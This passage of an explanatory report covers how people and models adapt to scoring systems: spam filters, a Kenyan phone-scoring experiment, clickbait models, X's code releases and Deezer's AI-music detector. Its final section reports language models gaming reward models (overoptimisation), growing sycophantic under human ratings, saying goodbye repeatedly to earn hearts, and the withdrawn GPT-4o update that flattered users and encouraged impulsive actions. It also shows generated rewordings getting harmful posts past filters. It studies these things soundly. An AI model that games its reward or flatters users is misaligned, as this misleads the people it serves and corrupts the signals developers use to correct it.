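Suppose 10% of a filter's training posts were spam, and it gives a new post a 30% chance of being spam. If the small network predicts that spam will rise to 30% of posts, the filter multiplies the 30% chance of spam by 3 and the 70% chance of not spam by 7/9. The results are 0.90 and 0.54, which rescale to a 62% chance of spam, so the filter now classifies the post as spam. The correction doesn't change the main model, so engineers can add it to an existing model. They can also replace the main model and keep the small network.

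Demirel and colleagues tested this over 200 simulated rounds in which the classes a model handled badly became more common. With the strongest shift, their correction raised average accuracy by 3.3 and 4.3 percentage points on two image datasets, compared with leaving the model alone. Knowing each class's true share in advance would have raised it by 9.4 and 6.9 points. On two text datasets, the correction gained 2.8 and 1.3 points. Fine-tuning the model on each round's data did worse than leaving it alone, because the class shares had changed again by the time the updated model was in use.

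The small network can also help engineers choose between models before launch. In one test it ranked three candidates correctly, although the model with the best accuracy beforehand turned out to be the worst:

| Model | Accuracy before launch | Predicted accuracy after launch | Actual accuracy after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.6% | 76.4% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 82.1% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| 3 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 75.9% |

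Three models are too few to establish how reliable these rankings are, and the predicted gap between models 2 and 3 was tiny.

The main limitation for moderation is that the correction assumes each class looks the same as before. It can adjust for a rise in the amount of spam, but not for a change in what spam looks like. It would have no effect in the cutoff example, where violating posts' scores change but their share of all posts doesn't. Engineers must also know which statistic drives the shift. In these experiments, the researchers programmed the simulation so that accuracy on each class drove it. The network typically adapted within ten updates. Ten updates would take most of a year with monthly retraining, and creators' habits could change in that time.

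### A field test in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested their method on real people, in what they believe was the first field experiment of its kind. They gave 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi an app that recorded how they used their phones. It imitated apps that use such data to decide who gets a loan. Customers have learned to game those lending apps. According to a Bloomberg report that the paper cites, one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm, then took $30,000 in a day.

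The researchers first measured how hard each behaviour was to manipulate. Each week they randomly assigned people a small reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, and recorded how much the behaviour changed. Outgoing texts were much easier to manipulate than outgoing calls, and incoming calls were harder still. The person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as the person at the 10th.

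They then offered people up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they were high earners. Some faced a rule from LASSO, a standard method that keeps only a few useful features, and others faced a rule that accounted for manipulation. The researchers told some people how the rule worked and gave them a calculator that showed what each change would earn. For guessing income, the LASSO rule deducted about 0.4 cents per text sent, and the manipulation-resistant rule about 0.1 cents.

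The error below is the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their real characteristics, across all the traits it tried to guess:

| Situation | LASSO rules | Manipulation-resistant rules |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, rule kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Researchers' model of the disclosed case | $7.78 | $4.02 |

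When people knew the rule, allowing for manipulation reduced the error by 11%, a statistically significant difference. For the income rule alone, the reduction was 5% and could have been due to chance. When the rule was secret, the overall reduction was 2% and not clearly different from zero. Most platforms keep their models secret, so their immediate benefit may be closer to 2%. That benefit might grow over time, since creators can study a ranking for years and each challenge lasted only a week.

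The model predicted the error of the resistant rules well but greatly overestimated how much gaming would hurt the LASSO rules. People were worse at gaming than the theory assumes. When they didn't know the rule, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the wrong direction. Even when they knew it, only 17% of the changes were both in the rewarded direction and statistically significant, partly because the estimates were imprecise. A platform that assumes perfect best responses may therefore reduce the weight on useful features more than it needs to.

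Measuring costs by experiment is slow, so the researchers also asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to rewards. The guesses correlated only 0.30 with the measured costs. The online appendix of August 2026 compares rules trained on the guessed and measured costs. For income, the researchers' model predicted an error of $3.88 with LASSO, $3.64 with the guessed costs and $3.59 with the measured ones, so the guesses achieved about four fifths of the gain from measuring. For intelligence, the guessed costs gave no gain. These are predictions from the fitted model, because the researchers didn't try the survey-based rules on anyone.

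The participants were phone users, not creators, and each rule used at most three features from a fixed list. Making more calls can't raise someone's income, so every response was gaming the rule. Creators can also improve their work, and they can invent a code word or format that isn't on any list of features, so no one can measure in advance how hard it is to change.

A similar experiment is feasible for features that a platform already scores, such as a video's length or the number of keywords in its description. The appendix explains how to estimate costs under a rule already in force by randomly varying the weights people face. It also shows that observing each person once gives almost the same cost estimates as observing them for many weeks, but only after averaging over many random samples of the data. A video site could vary the weight on keywords slightly between creators, tell them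 about it and see how many keywords they add. It would also need viewers' ratings of the changed videos, since the keyword count wouldn't be enough to tell whether a description had become more useful or just longer.

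## Changing what the model rewards and what it reveals

A platform that ranks videos by clicks can predict creators' responses perfectly and still get clickbait, because clickbait does bring in clicks. Training that anticipates responses helps the model predict its target, but it can't help when the target itself rewards gaming. The platform then has to reward something else and decide how much to tell creators about the new rule.

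### Why clickbait and quality rise together

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study creators who compete for a recommendation. Each creator chooses a level of quality *q* and an amount *g* of cheap tricks, such as misleading headlines or insults. Both increase engagement, but viewers benefit from quality and dislike tricks. In the simplest version of the model,

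engagement = *q* + *g*

viewer's benefit = α + *q* − *g*/*t*

creator's cost = *q* + γ*g*,

where α is the benefit of content that nobody put any effort into, *t* is the viewer's tolerance for tricks, and γ is the cost of a unit of tricks when a unit of quality costs 1. The model assumes that γ is below 1, so tricks are always the cheaper way to raise engagement.

Viewers would leave if they got an item whose benefit to them was below zero, so the platform recommends the item with the most engagement among the rest. That item's creator gains 1. Immorlica and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no creator could do better by changing their own content while the others kept theirs.

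Suppose α is 0 and *t* is 1, and a creator makes a video with a quality of 0.3. Adding tricks is the easiest way to beat a rival, so the creator adds 0.3 units, the most the viewer will accept at that quality. To use more tricks, the creator must also raise the quality. Quality and tricks therefore rise together, and the best videos have the most misleading headlines. The paper proves this for viewers who all have the same tolerance, provided tricks take some effort. If tolerances differ, the pattern holds among videos aimed at viewers with the same tolerance.

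To check this prediction, the researchers used a survey of 1,730 Twitter users about the top ten tweets in their personalised and chronological feeds. They measured tricks by how angry the author seemed, and quality by the number of likes. Angrier tweets did tend to have more likes, but the correlations were weak, at 0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed, the correlation was practically zero.

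This is weak support for the model. Likes are a form of engagement, so the correlation may only mean that anger attracts likes. Many other emotions were also correlated with more likes, including positive ones, which are hard to regard as tricks.

### What happens when a platform ranks by engagement

Ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. Suppose two creators compete, tricks take no effort and α is 1. Half the viewers tolerate almost no tricks, and the other half have a tolerance of 0.5. Each creator can either avoid tricks to keep the intolerant viewers or use as many as the tolerant viewers will accept. The paper's formulas give an average of 0.41 units of engagement per visit. In a quarter of cases, both creators pursue the tolerant viewers, and the intolerant viewers find nothing worth watching.

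If the platform ranked by quality instead, nobody would use tricks. Both creators would compete for the whole audience, which would give them more reason to invest in quality, and the average visit would produce 0.67 units of engagement. Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement when there are two creators, free tricks and many groups of viewers with well-separated tolerances. Their numerical estimates suggest that two groups are enough. If all viewers have the same tolerance, ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality.

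Ranking by engagement can also leave viewers worse off than random recommendations. Suppose all viewers have the same tolerance, tricks take no effort and α is again 1. Under an engagement ranking, creators add tricks until the viewer's benefit is zero. Under random recommendations, neither tricks nor quality brings extra views, so creators add neither, and viewers get a benefit of 1 from this effortless content. The paper proves that random recommendations are better for viewers whenever they share one tolerance and α is above zero. If α is zero or less, viewers don't benefit under either method, and if tolerances differ, either method can be better for them. Effortless content on a real platform may well be spam, in which case α would be low and random recommendations would help viewers little.

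The most surprising result is that average quality can fall when tricks become more expensive. With two creators, α = 0 and *t* = 1, the formulas give these figures:

| Cost of tricks, γ | Highest quality anyone offers | Average quality of what viewers watch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

A recommendation is worth 1, so no creator will spend more than 1 to get it. If tricks are free, creators can spend all of that on quality. If γ is 0.5, a third of their spending goes on tricks, which leaves less for quality. Ranking by quality would give an average quality of 0.67 whatever tricks cost.

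Creators here don't turn to honest work when cheating gets harder, though we would normally expect them to. This is because the model assumes that all viewers have the same tolerance, that the value of a recommendation is fixed, and that tricks still take less effort than quality even as they get harder. Immorlica and colleagues don't consider making tricks so much harder that γ exceeds 1, but by the same arithmetic creators would then abandon tricks. Average quality, which can fall when tricks get slightly harder, would return to 0.67.

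The result also requires viewers to recognise tricks before they watch, which the paper describes as a simplification. Clickbait often works because people can't recognise it in advance. If viewers in the example never left, creators would use only tricks, and quality could not fall any further.

Lower quality doesn't necessarily mean viewers are worse off either. In every row of the table, the tricks exactly cancel the quality, so the viewer's benefit is zero. If α is 1 instead, raising γ from 0 to 0.5 cuts average quality from 0.67 to 0.14 but raises the viewer's average benefit from 0 to 0.08. A platform that cares about its viewers should therefore be wary of making tricks easier to raise quality.

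### Asking viewers instead of counting clicks

Ranking by quality does well in the model, but platforms often can't observe quality. Immorlica and colleagues call this ranking an idealised baseline and suggest approximating it with occasional feedback from users.

Facebook now uses such feedback for Reels, its short videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which viewers in randomly chosen sessions rate how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5. When Meta's earlier rules identified a video as a good match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In tests with over 10 million users, adding the model to the ranking increased high survey ratings by 5.4%, reduced low ones by 6.84% and increased total engagement by 5.2%.

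These results are encouraging, but they come from A/B tests, which miss most of how creators adapt. The gain in engagement probably came from matching existing videos to viewers more accurately. The survey model also takes the main ranking model's predictions of viewers' behaviour as inputs, so a trick that inflates those predictions may inflate the predicted survey score too. Meta can correct this only by retraining the model after enough viewers have rated such videos badly.

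A platform can also reward an outcome that comes later than a click, such as a user's return the next day. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users of a large social media platform how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. The answers predicted next-day return better than engagement signals did, and better than asking whether a video matched users' interests or was worth their time. When the researchers added a model that predicts these answers to the ranking system, retention and engagement improved over a 14-day test.

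A misleading thumbnail is more likely to win a click than a return visit, so this measure should be harder to game. But people who watch compulsively may truthfully answer that they are very likely to return. Matching people's interests can harm them too. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, a November 2026 finding that isn't final, describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. A user drawn into such videos might well report that the videos match their interests. A survey that asks whether the time was well spent comes closer to what the platform needs to know, even if it predicts return visits less well.

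### Reducing the reward for cheap signals

A platform can give less weight to easily inflated signals if it can separate them from the rest. Twitter's retweet count, for example, combined plain retweets with those that add a comment. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that offensive tweets attract retweets with comments, while better tweets attract plain retweets.

In the model, a small reduction in the weight on tricks may have no effect. Suppose γ is 0.25, α is 0 and *t* is 1, and the platform ranks by *q* + *kg*, where *k* is that weight. Cutting *k* from 1 to 0.5 changes nothing, because tricks still add more to the score per unit of effort than quality does. Once *k* falls below 0.25, creators stop using tricks. Average quality rises from 0.53 to 0.67, and the viewer's benefit rises from 0 to 0.67. The change would be more gradual with real creators, because the effort required varies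 among them, but one small cut without an effect still wouldn't show that the weight doesn't matter.

Some platforms have instead given a high weight to signals that creators can easily influence. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, report the weights released with Twitter's code in 2023. A reply was worth 27 times as much as a like, and a reply that drew a reaction from the post's author was worth 150 times as much as a like. Authors can produce more of these exchanges by answering people who reply to them.

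Social Media Examiner reports that Facebook is demoting reposts, simple clips and reaction videos that add no meaningful commentary. This reduces the reward for content that takes almost no work, but Facebook has to judge what counts as meaningful, and creators can respond by adding just enough commentary to pass.

### Exposure and money

A platform could give creators some exposure regardless of their score. If it assigned 10% of views at random in the example above, the remaining views would be worth 0.9 to the winner instead of 1. Creators would reduce both quality and tricks by 10%, so their ratio would stay the same. Random exposure is more useful for collecting reference samples and giving new creators a chance than for changing that ratio.

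Chronological feeds also give exposure that doesn't depend on a predicted score. Instagram has offered them since 2022, and European law requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommender that doesn't profile the user. Creators can game a chronological feed by posting more often, so a platform would need to limit how much of the feed one account can fill.

Paying the most able creators may be better than giving them ever more exposure. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, model a platform that can reward creators with attention, money or both. Beyond a certain point, giving an able creator more exposure means showing their work to people who don't care about the subject, which payments avoid. Under a fairly mild condition, the platform's best policy is to reward creators below a certain level of ability with exposure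 alone, and to give those above it a fixed amount of exposure plus payments. When advertising becomes more profitable, the platform replaces some unwanted recommendations with payments, which makes the feed more relevant.

In that model, creators can raise quality but can't use tricks. Paying by the view only makes winning more valuable. In the clickbait model, doubling the value of a recommendation doubles both quality and tricks. Payments based on survey ratings would favour quality more, as long as creators couldn't arrange the ratings. But paying for good work doesn't guarantee better work. Weibo's payments for corrections increased their number but apparently not their quality.

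Platforms also control only part of what creators earn. Chen, Li and Preuss cite a projection that US social media creators will get 59% of their 2026 revenue from sponsored content and 24.4% from platform payouts. Sponsors generally want an audience, so creators may chase views even if the platform pays for something else.

### Whether to publish the rule

Keeping a scoring rule secret makes it harder to game. In the phone experiment in Kenya, disclosure increased the error of ordinary scoring rules about twice as much as it did for rules designed to resist manipulation. A platform therefore loses less accuracy by publishing a rule if it designed the rule expecting people to know it.

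People who want a larger audience read published code. After X updated its code in May 2026, helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* explained what the update meant for anyone "trying to be seen on the platform". Such guides show demand for this information but don't show that it works, and honest creators can use them too. Disclosure is riskier in moderation. Bekavac and Mayer accept that fully disclosing moderation rules or safety thresholds would let coordinated groups evade them.

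Secrecy hurts honest creators because they have to guess, like the film narrators who disguised the word "first". Immorlica and colleagues add that creators waste effort working out how to game a secret metric. Publishing the metric would mean tricks take less effort, which raises average quality in their model. This argument depends on the fragile result about high-effort tricks, so it only weakly supports publishing the metric. The support is even weaker for moderation, because an audience that wants harmful posts won't leave when it finds them.

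Publishing ranking code has a clearer benefit for auditors. Bekavac and Mayer traced X's code and found that the 2023 releases multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who didn't. The explicit boosts no longer run in the 2025 release, but the checkmark is still an input to the ranking model. The code showed the mechanism and size of a boost that outsiders could have suspected from view counts alone.

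The same audit shows how little a code release can reveal. The 2025 version contains about 615,000 lines, but Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where running code depends on something X left out. All 30 ranking weights are set to zero, with the real values stored elsewhere, so creators can see which reactions X predicts but not which ones it rewards. The code also includes labels such as "spam" and "slop" that X's language model, Grok, assigns to posts, but doesn't define them.

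X has since replaced this code. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X's owner, Elon Musk, promised monthly releases with notes on what had changed, and X published a rewritten system on 20 January 2026. An update on 15 May added a version that outsiders can run, with a small trained model. The *x-algorithm* documentation from xAI, the company behind Grok, states that the system no longer uses any hand-designed features. A Grok-based model predicts how each user will react to a post, and the score is a weighted combination of those predictions. Much of what creators want to know is now in the trained model's parameters, so they can't learn it by reading the code. LexisNexis reports that after the January release, users across the political spectrum still complained of sudden drops in reach.

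Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language, including the most significant criteria, but doesn't require them to publish code. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a plain-language explanation updated in June 2026, says that several models select a reader's videos and that the models and their inputs change frequently. A creator can learn roughly how the feed works from such a page, but not why a particular video failed.

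The Act also gives approved researchers access to non-public data for studying systemic risks. Bekavac and Mayer note that the Act neither mentions nor excludes source code. This access could give auditors details that would be dangerous to publish.

Even data that is already public has been difficult for researchers to access. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Under the plan described in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 16 July, X has six months to provide better access to public data and a better advertising archive. The plan doesn't cover the ranking weights. The board of national regulators that advised the Commission considered the plan insufficient.

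Even researchers with access may not get the data they need to study adaptation. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, compared the data TikTok sends to a user's browser with the data it gives researchers, and found that researchers received 32 of 186 fields. The fields missing at TikTok and Instagram were mostly the platforms' own signals, including moderation labels and marks for demoted posts.

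The case for publishing is therefore strongest for a ranking's goals, any advantage people can buy, and the reasons for decisions about a creator's own posts. Honest creators need this information most, and it reveals little about how a filter detects violations. Exact thresholds and detection methods are better shared only with auditors, in confidence. Auditors also need the records of demoted posts to compare what creators made before and after a platform reduced their reach.

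## When a language model writes the content

So far the creators have mostly been people. A language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, can take their place in two ways. People may use one, or a similar music or video generator, to make content for a platform. Or a developer may be training the language model, using a classifier to score its answers and adjusting the model to raise the scores.

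### When trying again costs nothing

Rewording a post by hand takes time, so most people give up after a few attempts. If a filter wrongly passes 5% of the versions of a harmful post, someone who tries three versions has a 14% chance of getting one through. With 50 versions written by a language model, the chance is 92%. The real figure would be lower, because the calculation treats the versions as independent and versions from one model resemble each other.

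If engineers count the version that gets through as harmless, retraining repeats the filter's mistake, as with the respelled tags on Instagram. A platform that keeps the failed versions can send reviewers any new post that closely resembles one it has just removed.

Generators can improve a ranking. Earlier, video A overtook the better video B because A's creator could change a feature four times as easily. If a generator cut the difficulty to 0.5 for both creators, with the same weight of 2, A would rise from 3 to 7 and B from 4 to 8, which restores the right order. If only A's creator had the generator, A would reach 7 and B only 4.5. In this model, the ranking is worst while only some creators use generators.

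### Generated music on Deezer

The streaming service Deezer has run a detector for AI-generated music since early 2025. That November, Deezer (2025) reported receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, over 34% of all deliveries. By June 2026 the number was nearly 75,000, or more than 44%, according to Music Week's *Deezer launches online AI music detector covering 20 streaming platforms*. In October, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reported nearly 90,000 a day, and more than half of all deliveries on peak days. Some of the rise may come from better detection, since Deezer has worked on recognising music from generators that the detector wasn't trained on.

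Generated tracks get only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If that fraud rate still applied, genuine listening to generated tracks could be as little as 0.15–0.45% of all streams. This share reflects more than demand, because Deezer keeps detected tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so the detector helps keep their audience small. The figures also leave out any generated track that the detector missed.

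A detected track gets a label and no recommendations, so an uploader who wants listeners has a reason to make it pass as human-made. That reason will be stronger once users can exclude detected tracks from their search results, which will be possible before the end of 2026. In a survey for Deezer, 45% of streaming users said they would like to filter out such music. Uploaders who fake their own streams probably care less about recommendations. They have more reason to adapt to the system that looks for fake listening, because Deezer refuses to pay royalties on any manipulated streams.

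No published study seems to have measured whether uploaders have changed their tracks in response to the detector. Laboratory tests show only that they could. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, report that detectors with near-perfect accuracy on unedited generated tracks do much worse after simple edits. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, had already warned that their detector's 99.8% accuracy was "not the end of the story".

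Deezer could look for adaptation by following accounts whose tracks it has flagged. If an account keeps uploading at the same rate but the detector stops flagging its tracks, the uploader may have learned to evade the detector or may have started recording real music. Ordinary listeners couldn't tell which, because 97% of people in Deezer's survey failed to distinguish generated music from human-made music in a blind test. Engineers can get reliable labels by generating tracks themselves, but those tracks won't contain whatever changes uploaders have made.

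### One round of training on human ratings

When the language model is itself in training, the classifier that scores its answers is called a *reward model*. The usual procedure is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. One round goes as follows:

1. The language model writes two answers to each of many prompts.
2. People choose the better answer in each pair.
3. Engineers fit the reward model, which gives every answer a score *R*. They fit it so that 1/(1 + e^(*R*₂ − *R*₁)) matches the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning.
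4. Engineers train the language model to write answers with a high value of *R* − *c* log(*p*/*p*₀), where *p* is the probability that the current language model writes the answer and *p*₀ is the probability that the original one would have.
5. The changed language model writes new pairs of answers, people rate them, and engineers retrain the reward model.

Step 4 has the same form as the best response in strategic classification, except that the developer sets the cost *c*. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explicitly draw this connection in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Each reward model leads to its own distribution of answers, so a reward model can be a stable point like any other classifier. They add that Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem generally doesn't apply, because a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the answers.

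In step 4, training moves the language model away from the original model's answers, which are the only ones the reward model has learned from. The reward model's scores keep rising, but people's opinion of the answers levels off or falls. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*, and it is a form of gaming. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists repetitive, overlong and stylistically exaggerated answers among the results.

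Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even with unlimited ratings of the original answers, the reward model that best fits those ratings is generally not the one that best fits the new answers. This is because a reward model can't reproduce human preferences exactly. Similarly, the straight line that best fits part of a curve depends on which part is measured.

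### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf and colleagues tested whether relabelling closes the gap. They trained a language model with 410 million parameters against reward models with 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters and supplied the "true" scores. In each of four rounds, it compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers ran most versions of the experiment eight times.

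They used the average of log(*p*/*p*₀) to measure how far the language model had moved. In the first round, the true score collapsed once this distance passed about 200. The penalty did little to prevent this because *c* was 0.0001, so a distance of 200 subtracted only 0.02 points. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive even at large distances. The reward model's scores also moved closer to the true ones with each round.

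Improvement slowed after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version. The average scores also showed only part of the problem. When the researchers compared the whole spread of scores, the reward model and the judge still diverged as the language model moved far from its starting point.

Training the reward model on the ratings from all rounds worked best, but by the fourth round this meant four times as much data as the latest round alone. When the amount of data was held fixed, sampling from every round worked only slightly better than using the latest ratings. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having more ratings rather than from including earlier rounds.

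The language model's starting point in each round also mattered, and restarting from the original was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous round's model instead, the model overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average true score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of earlier versions gave steady improvement but didn't fix the worst runs.

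This is good evidence that relabelling corrects a reward model that misjudges unfamiliar answers, at least for small models. But the judge in the experiment had fixed standards and was right by definition. Human raters can drift in their standards and be fooled by persuasive wrong answers, so more rounds of their ratings may not improve the reward model as much.

Human ratings are also slow and expensive to collect, so Ackermann and colleagues tried to reuse old ones. They gave more weight to comparisons between answers that the current language model was likely to write. If the current model was three times as likely as the original model to write one answer and half as likely to write the other, the comparison would count 1.5 times as much. A further step then made the weights more equal. In a test on summaries, again with a larger reward model as judge, summaries from a model with standard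 training beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. Reweighting once raised this to 71.4%, and reweighting twice to 73.6%.

However, the method also changed the penalty, measuring distance from a recent version of the language model instead of the original. In a separate comparison with one run each, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain may therefore have come from letting the language model move further from the original. Reweighting the old data also provides little information about kinds of answer missing from it.

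### When raters prefer the wrong answer

Retraining works less well if the error is in the ratings. *Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when this makes its answers less accurate. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of human ratings in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

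Raters' slight preferences can have a large effect on what a language model writes. If two answers are equally good but raters choose the more agreeable one 55% of the time, an accurate reward model will score that answer log(0.55/0.45), or 0.2 points, higher. The average value in step 4 is highest when each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(*R*/*c*) and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. With *c* = 0.1, a language model that originally gave the agreeable answer half the time will give it 88% of the time.

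New ratings don't correct this, because people still choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time and the retrained reward model scores it higher by the same margin. If each round of training starts from the original language model, the share of agreeable answers stays at 88%. If each round starts from the previous round's model and the penalty is measured from that model, the share reaches 98% in the second round.

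*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cautions that the earlier evidence for this kind of amplification in real training is mostly observational and often can't separate the effect of the reward model from that of the training algorithm.

### Hearts and goodbyes

An experiment at Meta provides stronger evidence that a reward changes what a language model writes. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a reply, which users did for about one reply in a thousand. They then trained three language models that differed only in how much weight this prediction had, keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed. They randomly assigned users to one of the three models, and each model answered at least a million prompts.

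| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The language model trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both models trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts did increase, but only from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies.

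Before this, the reward model had been tested on ten earlier language models, none of them trained directly for hearts, so nothing had yet adapted to it. It looked very reliable in that test, where its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users.

Han and colleagues' experiment covered only one round, so it didn't test what would happen if Meta retrained the reward model on the new replies. Goodbyes in the middle of a conversation might have earned few hearts, which would have weakened the link between "bye" and hearts. Or users might have kept rewarding the warmer tone.

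### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

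OpenAI's usual pre-release checks missed the new model's sycophancy, which none of them tested for. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on the users' response and completed the launch on 25 April. The problem was clear by 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

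OpenAI's A/B tests use measures such as thumbs ratings, so this test was poorly suited to detecting whether training on thumbs ratings had gone wrong. If users reward agreement, a more agreeable model will do well in both the training and the test. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement OpenAI published earlier that week, also says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's account is a candid early assessment, not an experiment. The company didn't report training the same update without the thumbs data, so we can't tell how much that data contributed. OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy and to blocking launches over behavioural concerns even when A/B results are good.

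### How far the comparison with people holds

A language model trained to earn hearts and a political party writing to attract comments can both shift towards whatever content earns a reaction, and that content then becomes training data for the next classifier. The evidence is better for the language model, because Han and colleagues varied the reward and kept the rest of the training the same.

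Language models also adapt more thoroughly than people do. People have to guess what a platform rewards and often guess wrong, as in the phone experiment in Kenya. A language model's training uses the reward model's scores directly, for up to 300,000 answers in Ackermann and colleagues' summary experiment. A person who posted once a day would need more than 800 years to get that much feedback. A flaw in a reward model is therefore more likely to affect the model's answers than a similar flaw in a ranking is to affect people's posts.

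But the developer has controls that a platform lacks. It can raise the cost *c*, stop training early or restart from the original language model. Restarting also makes the basic distribution map more realistic, because the answers then depend on the current reward model and not on earlier ones.

These controls don't extend to the raters, so users who have grown used to agreeable answers may still prefer them after a restart. A platform like Deezer has none of these controls, because other companies run the generators that its uploaders use.

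### Training on real and generated text

Restarting a language model doesn't remove the text that earlier versions have already produced, and some of it may end up in the training data for later ones. Hardt analyses what happens when each new language model learns from a mixture of real text and text from its predecessor. If λ is the generated share, then

*P*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)*P*\* + λ*P*ₜ,

where *P*\* gives the probability of each possible next word in real text and *P*ₜ gives the language model's predictions in round *t*. Real text acts as the stable signal. Each round multiplies the gap between the predictions and real text by λ, so even with 90% generated text, the gap halves in seven rounds.

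The gap still disappears if the share of real text shrinks slowly enough, as in 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the share starts at 10% and halves every round, about 81% of the original gap never closes. With no real text at all, the predictions never change.

Keeping all the old text makes progress far slower. Suppose the pool starts with one batch of text, and each round adds another batch of the same size, 10% of it real. By Hardt's formula, halving the gap then takes about 1,500 rounds instead of seven. Wolf and colleagues' finding that keeping everything worked best is consistent with this, because they used the old text differently. They kept answers together with a judge's ratings, so the reward model could learn even from bad answers. In Hardt's pool, the language model learns to imitate the old text, including its mistakes.

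The analysis assumes that each language model fits its training data perfectly, which real ones don't. This assumption rules out an effect reported in earlier work that Hardt cites, where repeated training on generated text caused a model to lose some of the variety in the original data.

It also assumes that the real text is unaffected by the language model. Some of the text counted as real will be undetected generated text. If a tenth of it is generated, a 10% share of real text is really 9%, which slows progress only slightly. It is a bigger problem if people start to write like language models, much as children took "unalive" from TikTok into their school essays. *P*\* would then move towards the language model's style, and the gap could close without the predictions getting any closer to how people used to write. Text from before language models were common could serve as a reference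 sample, but it would become more dated over time.
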